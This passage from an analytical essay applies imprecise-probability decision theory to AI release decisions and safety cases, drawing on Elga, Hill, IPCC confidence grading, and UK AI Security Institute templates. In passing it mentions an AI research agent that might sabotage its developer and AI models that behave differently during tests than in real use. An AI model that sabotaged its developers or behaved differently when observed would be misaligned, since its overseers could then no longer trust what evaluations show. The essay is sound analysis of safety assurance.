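| Half of the full-release risk | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.9 |
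| A fifth | 0.56 | 0.44 | −0.4 |
| A tenth | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.1 |

Limited release beats holding back in seven of the nine cases. It does worse only if model C is right and vetting cuts the risk by a factor of less than about 8.3. The board can now investigate whether vetted customers might resell their access or attackers could steal it, which is a narrower question than whether the system is safe. It can also revise the plan by capping the number of customers or cutting off access when breaches pass a set rate.

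The conditions for failure matter more than the count of seven successes in nine cases, which is not a probability and which analysts could raise by adding mild cases to the table. Like every interval built from a list of models, this one can also leave out harms that the models don't include. If the board reserves more than about 0.1 percent for harms outside the three models, and assumes that vetting would reduce those harms tenfold too, the upper probability rises above 0.006 and holding back has a better worst case than limited release.

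For this kind of analysis, a safety claim has to include the conditions it depends on. If a company claims only that "the yearly probability of catastrophe is below 0.001", an analyst has no assumptions to vary. Adding "if the tests capture the system's real abilities and the safeguards fail independently" gives the analyst two assumptions to test. The company also has to provide a risk model that others can rerun with their own assumptions. If the plan relies on changing course later, the claim should specify warning signs that would appear before a catastrophe, and the company must be able to act on them. For example, it can withdraw access sold through its own interface, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

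### Elga's case for exact probabilities

The difficulty of finding a good decision rule has led some philosophers to reject imprecise probabilities altogether. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities, because no acceptable rule connects imprecise ones to action. He imagines someone who will receive two offers, one straight after the other, about a statement H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

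- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, will not change their opinion about H between them, and cares only about money, valuing every dollar equally. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5 whatever the weather, so it is better than rejecting both, which gains nothing. Elga's main premise is that a rational person in this situation will accept at least one bet. They need not accept both, since someone nearly sure of rain would rather take Bet B alone.

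People with exact probabilities satisfy this premise automatically. If their probability for H is p, Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and Bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars. Bet A is favourable when p is below 0.6 and Bet B when p is above 0.4, so at least one is always favourable. Suppose instead that the person's probability is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A is then worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and Bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10. Under a permissive rule such as E-admissibility, the person may refuse Bet A and then refuse Bet B. Levi saw that his theory allowed this and accepted it, because he thought nobody had to use the same distribution for both choices. Elga finds that implausible but admits that he has no further argument against it.

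His next premise is that stricter rules defeat the purpose of imprecise probabilities. Someone who bets according to the midpoint of the interval, 0.45, will accept both bets, but must also value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. If the evidence is too thin to justify a probability of 0.45, it also seems too thin to justify that price.

The remaining possibility is a rule that makes each bet optional on its own but forbids refusing both, and Elga considers three versions. On the first, refusing Bet A narrows the person's interval to between 0.6 and 0.8, which makes Bet B attractive. He objects that people would then have to change their opinion about the rain without new evidence, and that choosing to wear a raincoat would make them more confident that it will rain. On the second, anyone who refuses Bet A thereby forms a plan to accept Bet B. On the third, refusing either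 bet is rational by itself, but refusing both is irrational.

Elga rejects the last two proposals for the same reason. Suppose Sally, who has an imprecise probability for rain, is deciding whether to take Bet B. In one case she has already refused Bet A, and in the other she was never offered it. In both cases she stands to win or lose the same money from this point on, and she cares about nothing else. Elga concludes that rationality must require the same of her in both cases, but these proposals would criticise her for refusing Bet B only in the first.

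### Replies about plans and sequences

Defenders of planning can answer that Sally should compare whole plans before the first offer. Under every distribution in her set, accepting both bets is worth $5 and refusing both is worth nothing, so even the permissive rules exclude the plan to refuse both. They still allow her to take only Bet A or only Bet B. Philosophers disagree about whether a plan that was reasonable at the start gives her a reason to follow it later. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, known for the theory of resolute choice, hold that it sometimes does, because people who keep to their plans are better at getting what they want. Elga finds a bare rule against breaking plans unconvincing.

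Planning may be easier to defend for a company than for Sally. A board can write a plan into its procedures and hold managers accountable for departing from it, so the plan binds them even if nobody would regret dropping it. Companies do face pairs of choices like Elga's. One safety measure might help only if the tests understate the system's abilities, and another only if they do not. Two committees that judged these measures separately could each reject one, although adopting both would have guaranteed a gain.

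Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich gave a different reply that does not depend on keeping to plans. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepted that his argument fails against maximin if the person foresees their own later choices. After accepting Bet A, they would also accept Bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone has a worst expected value of −$5. After refusing Bet A, they would refuse Bet B, whose worst expected value is −$7.50, and end up with nothing. Because they foresee this, they accept both bets.

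However, maximin can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. One of Bradley's examples uses a fair die and a coin of unknown bias. If the die lands even, a person wins £6 on tails and nothing on heads, whatever they choose. If it lands odd, option c pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, while option d pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. Before the die is rolled, c has an expected value of £5 if the coin lands heads and £3 if it lands tails, while d has an expected value of £1 on heads and £7 on tails. Maximin favours c because its worst case is £3, compared with £1 for d. But if the person learns that the die has landed odd, the worst case is nothing for c and £2 for d, so they will switch to d. A person who foresees the switch would pay up to £2 not to see the die before choosing. A board that follows maximin could likewise have a reason to turn down a free test result.

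Even if Elga is right about individuals, his conclusion does not require the board to use a single number. He allows that different exact probabilities may be reasonable on the same evidence, so the three teams in the release example could each rationally hold a different one, and the board would still have three. His argument does give the board a good reason to judge connected decisions together.

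### Holding forecasters to account for ranges

A range is useful to a board only if the people who supply it have a reason to report what they believe. For exact probabilities, a strictly proper score such as the Brier score provides that reason. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) shows what goes wrong when someone tries to extend such a score to intervals.

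To score an interval forecast, the scorer might count the outcome as 1 or 0 and square its distance from the nearer end of the interval, with lower scores being better. A forecast of "0 to 1" then gets a perfect score of 0 every time. Adding a penalty for width prevents this but rewards false precision. If the penalty equals the width, a forecast of 0.25 to 0.75 scores 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625 whatever happens, while an exact forecast of 0.5 scores only 0.25. Someone who holds the wider view would therefore get a better score by reporting 0.5 instead.

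Adjusting the penalty cannot solve the problem. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that, under any continuous single-number score, some interval scores no better than some other report, whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who believes that interval therefore has no reason to prefer reporting it. The philosopher James Joyce holds that beliefs are rational or not according to how close they are to the truth, and also that they should be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he cannot keep both views.

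Scorers can do better by scoring the two ends of a forecaster's interval separately. Suppose a forecaster reports r as the lower end and receives a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 + r² if it does not. If the event has probability x, the expected penalty is 1 + r² − 2rx, which is highest when x is at the bottom of the forecaster's interval. A forecaster who uses maximin minimizes that worst case by reporting exactly the bottom of the interval. A mirror-image score elicits the top. The scorer cannot just add the two scores, because someone who knows nothing would then receive a penalty of 2 for an honest "0 to 1" and only 1.5 for an exact 0.5. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead compare forecasts on one end first and use the other end only to break ties. Their proof covers forecasters who follow maximin, or who apply it to the E-admissible reports, so the scorer has to know how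 the forecaster makes decisions.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, argue that scoring fails because different reports are best under different distributions in a forecaster's set, and the forecaster has no basis for choosing among those reports. They therefore have the decision-maker who will use the forecast announce in advance how to combine the distributions, for example by averaging them or by taking the worst case. The forecaster receives a fixed fee and a share of whatever the decision-maker gains from the resulting action.

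Under this scheme, forecasters never lose by being honest, but they may be paid just as much for a less informative report. Suppose the board announces that it will use maximin. It will choose limited release whether a forecaster reports the full range of 0.0002 to 0.005 or only 0.005. The payment is the same either way, but if the forecaster reports only 0.005, the board never learns that two of the models gave estimates below the threshold.

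To close this gap, Singh and colleagues have the decision-maker draw the rule at random after the forecast arrives. Each possible rule is a different set of weights on the distributions at the edges of the forecaster's set, and the forecaster knows only the odds of each. Leaving out part of the range could then lead the decision-maker to a worse action and reduce the forecaster's share. They prove that full honesty is strictly best if every set of weights has some chance of being drawn and the available actions are varied enough for the best ones to identify the forecast. The board's three options are not varied enough, because any two ranges that lie wholly between 0.00044 and 0.006 lead to limited release under all weights, so the payments could not distinguish them.

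The scheme would be hard to use for catastrophes. The board can find out what full release leads to only by releasing the model, so the random draw would sometimes have to determine whether the model is released, and no responsible board could agree to that. The board would also learn very little about the forecaster from a year without a catastrophe, because exact forecasts of 0.0002 and 0.005 would then differ in their Brier scores by only about 0.000025. Scoring is more promising for frequent events, such as hired testers getting past the safeguards.

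### Who should choose the rule

Singh and colleagues argue that the decision-maker has to supply the rule, because forecasters could not settle on one without eliminating the uncertainty they are meant to report. Troffaes also makes the choice of rule depend on the decision-maker's goals. No test of the system can show whether the board should give the worst case a weight of 4 percent or 10 percent. The weight depends on how much danger is acceptable in exchange for the benefits, and someone accountable for the result should make that judgment.

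But the board is accountable mainly to the company's owners, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A board that wanted full release could adopt the Hurwicz rule with a weight of 4 percent and describe this as its policy on risk. There is a strong case for having a regulator or legislature set at least a minimum level of caution for harms to outsiders, and letting the company choose among the options that meet it. Whoever sets the rule should do so before seeing the estimates, so that they cannot pick a rule to justify the decision they want.

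Analysts would still have great influence because they decide which models belong in the set. If they dropped model C, the interval would run from 0.0002 to 0.0008 and full release would pass the threshold test. The Hurwicz rule would then favor full release whenever the weight on the worst case was below about 41 percent, up from 5 percent. The choice of models can therefore matter more than the choice of rule. Analysts can also make the result too cautious. If model C's team chose its assumptions as a safety margin rather than as a serious account of how the system behaves, a board that applied maximin to them would count the same caution twice.

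*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) applies maximin to a credal set and gives the user two separate settings. One controls how much the method focuses on the worst outcomes under each distribution, and the other controls how well a distribution must fit the data to enter the set. At one extreme, the method minimises average loss under the single best-fitting distribution, and at the other it guards against every possible outcome. In the experiments, it reliably avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss of average performance.

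The board could ask for a similar separation. Its analysts would explain why each model is in the set and show which option each rule favours, and the board or regulator would decide how much caution to apply. These roles are hard to keep separate in practice, because deciding whether model C is plausible enough to include partly means judging how bad it would be to leave it out. Brian Hill has proposed a rule that makes this dependence explicit by requiring more confidence, and so a wider set, when the stakes are higher.

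## Attaching a confidence grade to a probability range

A board that works with a single credal set has to decide whether model C is in or out. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposed using several sets instead, one inside another, each with its own level of confidence. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, then used the same structure to explain how an IPCC confidence level could qualify a likelihood. (This is Richard Bradley, a different philosopher from Seamus Bradley, who criticised the decision rules.)

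### Nested sets

Experts sort the available probability distributions into tiers of plausibility. The most plausible tier forms the smallest set, and adding each further tier gives a larger set with a higher level of confidence. To report at a given level, the experts take the lowest and highest probabilities that the distributions in that set assign to the event. For example, someone's best estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow might be 40 to 60 percent. They could be more confident in a range of 30 to 70 percent, and more confident still in 10 to 90 percent. They gain confidence by widening the range, without any new evidence.

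*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2018) compares the sets to nested circles within a scientific community. The smallest circle contains the leading scientists, the next contains all full professors, the next all active researchers, and the largest every member. The community holds a statement about a probability with high confidence if every member accepts it, and with limited confidence if the leading scientists all accept it but the wider circles are not unanimous.

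The confidence levels are ranked but have no numerical values. Several other decision models multiply expected values by numerical confidence weights, which the IPCC does not provide. Bradley and colleagues doubt that someone who cannot settle on one probability would find it any easier to assign exact weights to many.

### The climate sensitivity example

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average surface temperature if carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial concentration. In its fifth assessment, the IPCC had high confidence that the sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C and extremely unlikely to be below 1°C. It had medium confidence that the sensitivity was very unlikely to be above 6°C.

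Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018) point out in *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* that these findings seem to conflict. If the middle range has a probability of at least 66 percent, values above 6°C can have a probability of at most about one-third. That conclusion follows from a high-confidence finding, so it should have high confidence too, yet the statement about values above 6°C has only medium confidence. The conflict disappears if confidence applies to a range of probabilities rather than a range of temperatures. Assessors can then have medium confidence that the probability of values above 6°C is below 10 percent and high confidence that it is below one-third.

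Bradley and colleagues illustrate this with five invented probability curves. The two in the most plausible tier produce the medium-confidence ranges, and adding the other three produces the wider high-confidence ranges.

| Climate sensitivity | Probability, medium confidence | Probability, high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6°C | 0–10% | 0–20% |
| Below 1°C | 0–1% | 0–5% |

The IPCC published only the top-left and bottom-right ranges. The other two depend on the invented curves, and different curves that fit the published findings equally well would give different ranges. Anyone who wants a complete set of ranges from an IPCC report therefore has to make some of the confidence judgments themselves.

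Findings about the same quantity are consistent if and only if a single family of nested sets could produce them all. For example, a company could not consistently have high confidence that a risk is below 0.1 percent but only medium confidence that it is below 0.5 percent.

### The release example in tiers

Suppose the board's analysts consider models A and B the most plausible and put model C in a second tier. They add a third tier with the 1 percent allowance for harms that none of the models includes.

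| Confidence | What the set contains | Yearly probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Models A and B | 0.0002 to 0.0008 |
| High | Models A, B and C | 0.0002 to 0.005 |
| Very high | All three, plus 1 percent for other harms | 0.0002 to about 0.015 |

The analysts have medium confidence, but not high confidence, that the risk is below the threshold of 0.001. They also do not have high confidence that the release is too dangerous, because their high-confidence range includes values on both sides of the threshold.

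The company could truthfully publish either "below 0.1 percent (medium confidence)" or "below 0.5 percent (high confidence)", but only the first would suggest that it had met its threshold. Bradley and colleagues found no case of the IPCC reporting the same outcome at two confidence levels, and they recommend doing so where the evidence allows. They argue that picking one level is a value judgment, since it appears to tell readers how cautious to be. If the company had to publish both statements, the board would see that the safety claim depends on setting model C aside.

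The result then depends on how the analysts sort the models into tiers. They might notice that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and move model C into the first tier. The medium-confidence range would become 0.0002 to 0.005, and the safety claim would no longer have even medium confidence.

### Higher stakes call for more confidence

Under Hill's decision rule, the more important a decision is, the more confidence a belief needs before it can play a role in that decision. In his example, a regional governor must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. Meteorologists disagree somewhat, but the governor accepts a probability of at most one in 100,000 that the fumes will reach the fields, and approves the factory. A second proposal would use the same land for genetically modified maize. The probability that its pollen reaches the fields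 is the same, but the benefits and the possible damage are both a thousand times as large. The governor no longer feels sure enough of the estimate and refuses.

Hill makes the comparison precise with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at least one ball is red and at least 990,000 are blue, and expert advisers estimate that no more than ten are red. A small bet wins $10,000 if a blue ball is drawn and loses $1 million if a red ball is drawn. A large bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand.

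| Highest probability of red | Value of the small bet | Value of the large bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001, from the advisers | $9,989.90 | $9,989,900 |
| 0.01, from what is certain | −$100 | −$100,000 |

Someone who values every dollar equally and applies maximin to one fixed set of probabilities must accept both bets or refuse both. Under Hill's rule, the governor can rely on the advisers for the small bet and rely only on what is certain for the large one.

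Under the rule, the decision-maker first measures the stakes, which Hill takes to be the worst consequence an option could have. A function he calls the cautiousness coefficient then maps those stakes to a confidence level, and therefore to a set. Finally, the decision-maker applies a criterion such as maximin to that set.

In the release example, full and limited release have nearly the same stakes, because vetting customers makes a catastrophe less probable without reducing how many people it would kill. The table shows the lowest expected value of each option at each confidence level, assuming that vetting cuts every kind of risk to a tenth.

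| Confidence required | Full release | Limited release | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0 |
| High | −4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Very high | about −14 | about −0.9 | 0 |

Under maximin, the company chooses limited release at the first two levels and holds the model back at the third. If it could not vet customers, it would release the model fully at medium confidence and hold it back at high confidence.

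The rule uses severity in the expected values and again in judging whether a probability estimate is acceptable. One could object that this counts severity twice, but in the second use, a more severe harm makes weakly supported estimates less acceptable without raising the probability itself.

A more awkward consequence arises when someone splits a decision into parts. A thousand small bets on the same draw from the urn amount to one large bet, yet the governor could accept each small bet and refuse the large one. Similarly, a company could treat selling its system to each of a hundred hospitals as a separate low-stakes decision, even though a shared flaw would affect them all at once.

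### A regulator's requirement

A regulator could, for example, turn the maxim into a rule that if a system could contribute to 1,000 or more deaths in one event, the developer must show with high confidence that the yearly probability of such an event is below 0.001. Full release would fail because the high-confidence range reaches 0.005. Limited release would pass with an upper limit of 0.0005 if the developer also has high confidence in the tenfold reduction from vetting. If vetting might reduce the risk only fivefold, the upper limit would be exactly 0.001, and limited release would fail.

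Before seeing any estimates, the regulator would have to publish a schedule of stakes and the confidence level each requires. It would also have to define what counts as a single decision, so that companies could not split a release into smaller ones. The schedule is a judgment about values, which Hill wants to keep separate from the experts' judgments about facts. When a board applies maximin to a single set, an outsider cannot tell whether a narrow set reflects good evidence or a willingness to gamble. With nested sets, the analysts sort the models into tiers and the regulator decides how many tiers to consider.

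The regulator would also need a definition of "high confidence" that every developer applied the same way. Bradley and colleagues compare the missing scale to the standard metre kept in Paris, and consider developing such a scale a major challenge. The definition would have to cover how the developer searches for rival models. Otherwise, a company that never commissioned model C could report 0.0002 to 0.0008 with high confidence because it had no other model to include. The regulator could require a model from an independent team and let reviewers propose others.

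The rule also needs a default for inconclusive cases. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, Hill (2016) treats a person's preference between options as indeterminate when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. One of his strategies for choosing anyway is to use only the beliefs the person holds with enough confidence. A regulator that wanted the developer to bear the burden of proof could refuse permission whenever the required range crossed the threshold.

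If a developer builds one high-confidence set of distributions for a whole safety case, and every distribution in it satisfies each of fifty probability statements, then every distribution satisfies all fifty together, so their conjunction also has high confidence. But engineers usually grade claims separately, and the chance that at least one grade is wrong can then grow unnoticed as claims are added. If each grade meant a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors were independent, all fifty would be right only about 8 percent of the time. The regulator should require a common family of sets for all the claims, not just separate "high confidence" labels.

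### Harris's objections

In *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, Harris argues that the IPCC could not apply this model coherently. The first objection concerns what the probabilities mean. The published distributions for climate sensitivity describe incomplete knowledge of a physical quantity, and researchers often build them from openly subjective assumptions, so they are hard to read as estimates of an objective chance. If they were such estimates, confidence could express how strongly IPCC authors believe that the correct distribution is in the set. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) likewise finds that neither a purely frequentist nor a purely Bayesian reading fits, because the IPCC uses both kinds of statistics to calculate likelihoods.

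Harris allows that the model might work where likelihood is objective, and parts of an AI safety case come close to this. If hired testers never get past the safeguards in 1,000 independent trials, the one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from zero to about 0.003, and the 99 percent interval from zero to about 0.0046. Hill uses intervals of this kind for a reactor component, with the wider one at the higher confidence level. The regulator can use them directly as nested ranges for that test. There is no comparable series of trials for estimating the yearly probability of catastrophe.

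The probabilities might instead express the authors' degrees of belief, given all the evidence. Harris considers this the more plausible reading but objects that authors seldom have a distribution that reflects all the evidence. Even for climate sensitivity, which is better studied than most quantities, one of the first studies to combine the various lines of evidence into a single distribution was published in 2020. A distribution from one study often uses only part of the evidence, so it does not represent anyone's overall belief, and Harris sees no sense in ranking such distributions.

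AI developers do not need a full curve when the question is whether a catastrophe happens within a year, because a single probability then specifies the whole distribution. Helgeson and colleagues make the same point about a two-way division of monsoon dates. The problem of partial evidence still applies, but only to some of the models. Model A uses records of past misuse and leaves out the tests of the new system, so its estimate of 0.0002 is a fragment in Harris's sense. Models B and C use the same steps and test results but make different assumptions about whether those results are reliable. They are rival interpretations of the same evidence, which is what the nested sets are supposed to contain. The board could repair the first tier by asking team A for a new estimate that also accounts for the tests.

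Harris's next objection, the most serious one for AI safety claims, is that nobody has a principled way to rank the distributions that are consistent with the evidence. Formal devices can record a ranking, and Hill traces them to a 1982 proposal by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, but they do not provide the criteria for it. Where there are plenty of data, analysts can rank distributions by how well they fit, much as Löhr and colleagues do when choosing which ones to include in a credal set. This does not help with models B and C. Both can fit the test results equally well, because model C's team thinks the system behaved differently during the tests.

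A regulator could define the tiers by procedure instead. The medium-confidence set might contain every model that a majority of independent reviewers finds credible, and the high-confidence set every model that at least one reviewer defends in writing. If reviewers had to defend in writing every model they found credible, the first set would lie inside the second. "High confidence" would mean that no reviewer had defended a model whose probability fell outside the range. The grade would depend on who the reviewers were, but outsiders could at least check how the regulator had chosen them.

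Helgeson and colleagues say that confidence expresses something like the "weight of evidence", a term from the economist John Maynard Keynes. They take it to include the quantity, quality and diversity of the evidence behind a probability statement. The IPCC gave the same likely range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5°C, in its first, second, third and fifth assessments, although the research behind it grew between 1990 and 2013. A higher confidence level could show that growth even when the range did not change.

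Harris replies that every distribution in the family is based on the same total evidence, so every subset of the family should have the same weight. The company in the release example runs no new tests when it moves from medium to high confidence. One could instead use more evidence for each level than for the last and recalculate the distributions, but the resulting sets might not be nested.

Harris is right that confidence in this model cannot simply mean the amount of evidence, but the same evidence can support a weak claim better than a strong one. If the safeguards failed 10 percent of the time, forty trials would pass without a failure only about 1.5 percent of the time. If they failed 1 percent of the time, forty trials would pass without a failure about 67 percent of the time. Forty clean trials are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 10 percent and poor evidence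 that it is below 1 percent. Confidence in this sense measures support for a particular range, and more testing can narrow the range without raising the confidence level. A company should not describe this grade as a measure of how much testing it has done, since it could have very high confidence that the rate is between 0 and 100 percent without doing any.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, answer that the critique rests on two misunderstandings. They defend trading precision for confidence and attribute the opposition to an "overzealous Bayesianism" that does not suit the IPCC. They also deny being committed to any one procedure for producing confidence judgments, and add that the IPCC's sixth assessment used a version of the procedure that Harris considers unworkable. The second reply successfully defends the consistency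 test, because authors can apply the test to their findings however they reached them. But a regulator setting a legal requirement must choose a procedure, so it still faces the ranking problem.

The sixth assessment's sea-level projections show that tiered ranges can work in a real report. The assessment combined rival projections, which differ in how they treat the ice sheets, into a narrower set of bounds labelled "medium confidence" and a wider set labelled "low confidence" (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023, *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*). The nested-set model gives the wider range more confidence, because its label describes the statement that the probability lies within the range. The sea-level label describes the less trusted projections that widen the bounds. Under the sea-level convention, the company would label 0.0002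 to 0.005 "low confidence", and the board might dismiss model C's estimate when it most needed to consider it. Any requirement for AI developers would have to state which convention it uses.

### Compared with a range and a separate grade

The company could avoid ranking its models by reporting "0.02 to 0.5 percent per year, limited evidence". But the board would not learn whether the evidence is weaker for the low end or the high end, or how much of the range it would have to disregard to conclude that the system meets the threshold.

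A separate grade also makes it harder to reason from one statement to another. Helgeson and colleagues object to procedures in which authors grade confidence before they consider likelihood, because each outcome then has one fixed grade. To avoid contradictions like the one about climate sensitivity, authors would have to give every part of a distribution the same grade, or deny that a grade carries over to a finding's logical consequences.

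But the separate grade describes the evidence directly. It can differ between a company that has tested for months and one that has tested for a week, even if their teams arrive at the same three estimates. Nested ranges would differ only if the analysts considered the amount of testing when they sorted the models.

For a board with three models, the best report is probably a list of the estimates, each with a short account of the evidence for and against it. The directors can then work out the range with and without model C themselves, and nobody has to claim a principled ranking of the models. A regulator needs more than a list because it must write its rule before anyone has built the models. It has to specify how much disagreement a developer may disregard. A required confidence level does this if the regulator has also fixed a procedure for deciding which models belong in each set.

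## Confidence grades in safety case templates and audits

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier AI systems, publishes templates and sketches that show developers how to build a safety case. A regulator could require a confidence grade for every claim in a safety case. The institute's examples contain almost no grades, and its researchers do not define confidence where they mention it.

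### The British templates

In an inability argument, a developer argues that a system could not cause a particular harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) make this argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their main claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They break this claim down by risk model, such as a non-expert using the system to find flaws in critical infrastructure, and use test tasks as proxies for the real attack. The system must not raise the non-expert's score on these tasks to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

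Goemans and colleagues don't give confidence grades to the claims in their safety case template. They describe the claims as "binary", meaning that a claim counts as 100 percent true once the developer has supported it. They expect real developers to be more confident in some claims than others, and suggest research on assigning probabilities. They also chose a qualitative limit on risk over a numerical one, because linking test scores to a numerical limit would imply more rigour than current methods have.

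In its announcement of the template, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the AI Security Institute says that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the thresholds. Evaluators are then less sure that the tests capture the system's abilities and that the thresholds are in the right place. More capable systems will need other arguments to reach "a sufficient degree of confidence", but the institute does not say how much is sufficient.

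The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for assessing safeguards against misuse. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, documents evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and justifies why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The last step is a yes-or-no judgment. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues also estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards and feed the result into a quantitative model of misuse. Their numbers measure the risk, but a reader would still need to know how far to trust the model.

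*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer trains the agent through debates in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The safety case depends on four claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, the game rewards correct answers, the agent's error rate stays below a limit ε during use, and errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm. ε limits how often the agent is wrong and does not measure the developer's confidence in the four claims.

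Buhl and colleagues state each claim in their sketch as true or false, but recommend using probabilities in a real safety case. They leave the evidence box blank in two places. One is for their assumption about what is most likely to make the training fail, which they call "mostly a hunch". The other is for whether small changes in the judgments fed into a debate could change its outcome. These blanks are more useful to a reviewer than an undefined "medium" would be, because they show where evidence is missing. They do not think anyone could yet make a strong argument from the sketch.

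In *Safety cases at AISI*, the AI Security Institute had already given its whole programme a kind of grade by warning readers not to expect its 2024 sketches to be "high-confidence". It explained that the methods depend on open research questions, that a failed search for flaws is evidence only if the search was good, and that researchers disagree widely about the risks and the remedies.

Other governments have published related documents, though not safety case templates. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is draft guidance from the American standards agency. In Singapore, companies that use the government's AI testing framework mark each process check as completed, not completed or not applicable. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice judge risks against tiers with built-in safety margins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview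 of the Code of Practice*.

A safety margin allows for uncertainty by moving the threshold instead of labelling the claim. If the board in the release example applied a twofold margin, it would accept only estimates below 0.0005, so model A would pass and model B would fail. The board would still have to decide how large a margin weak evidence calls for, which is much the same problem as choosing a grade.

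### Defeaters and residual doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method gives confidence a much larger role. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) notes that several industrial standards already grade the assurance a system needs, for example from 1 to 4 or from E to A. Bloomfield and Rushby wanted a principled way to make safety cases easier and cheaper at the lower levels.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in three stages. The developer first builds a positive case, in which every step follows logically and the evidence is strong enough to support the claims. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. Finally, the developer lists the remaining doubts and explains why they are small enough to accept.

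Suppose a company claims that it would take a dangerous system offline within a day, and cites a successful drill as evidence. A reviewer could challenge the claim by pointing to an occasion when managers kept a dangerous system running. The reviewer could also question the evidence, perhaps because nobody kept proper records of the drill. Or the reviewer could accept the records but doubt the inference from a drill to a real shutdown, since staff may act differently when a shutdown would cost the company money.

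In Assurance 2.0, a claim counts as unsupported until the developer has dealt with every defeater that affects it. Every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case, also counts as unsupported, however strong the other evidence is. The method therefore produces a verdict on the logic of the case before anyone calculates a probability.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate the weight of the evidence from the final probability of a claim. One of their measures of weight is the probability after the evidence minus the probability before it. A test that moves the board from 90 to 92 percent on one claim adds only 2 points, compared with 45 for a test that moves it from 40 to 85 percent on another. A grade based only on the final probability would rank the first claim higher, even though most of its support is the board's prior opinion. Barrett and colleagues point out that the method sets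 no cutoff for how much weight is enough.

Another approach is to count defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probabilities", which record how many of the identified defeaters the developer has resolved, so 8|8 means all eight were resolved. The count gives trivial and fatal defeaters equal weight. It can also make a less thorough search look better, because a team that found eight defeaters and resolved them all scores higher than one that found twenty and resolved nineteen.

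### Barrett and colleagues' cyber case

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber template, focusing on its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues had supported this claim with evidence of monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case and an emergency protocol. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the template for attaching evidence to the claim without an argument connecting the two. They regard such arguments, and an assessment of confidence in them, as normal features of a safety case.

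Barrett and colleagues had already supplied an argument for part of the claim. In their example, the company needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline: one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. The claim about each step needs evidence and an assumption about that evidence, for example that a shutdown drill resembles real conditions. The argument also assumes that the three steps follow one another without delay, which brings the total to seven components.

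They combined the confidence in these components in two ways. The product method multiplies the probabilities, as if the components were independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

For illustration, they gave six of the components probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The doubts in these six already add up to 1.3, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a lower bound of zero. The product method gives about 0.2. To reach 95 percent overall, each of the seven components, which together make up only a small fragment of a safety case, would need a probability of about 99.3 percent under either method.

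The zero is a lower bound, so it does not show that the claim is false. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the bound from the sum of doubts holds without it. The components probably depend on one another, because the same staff and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. If their weaknesses tend to occur together, the true figure could be well above 0.2, though it cannot exceed the smallest input, 0.6. The inputs are therefore compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.6, and the choice of method determines which value in that range the decision-maker sees.

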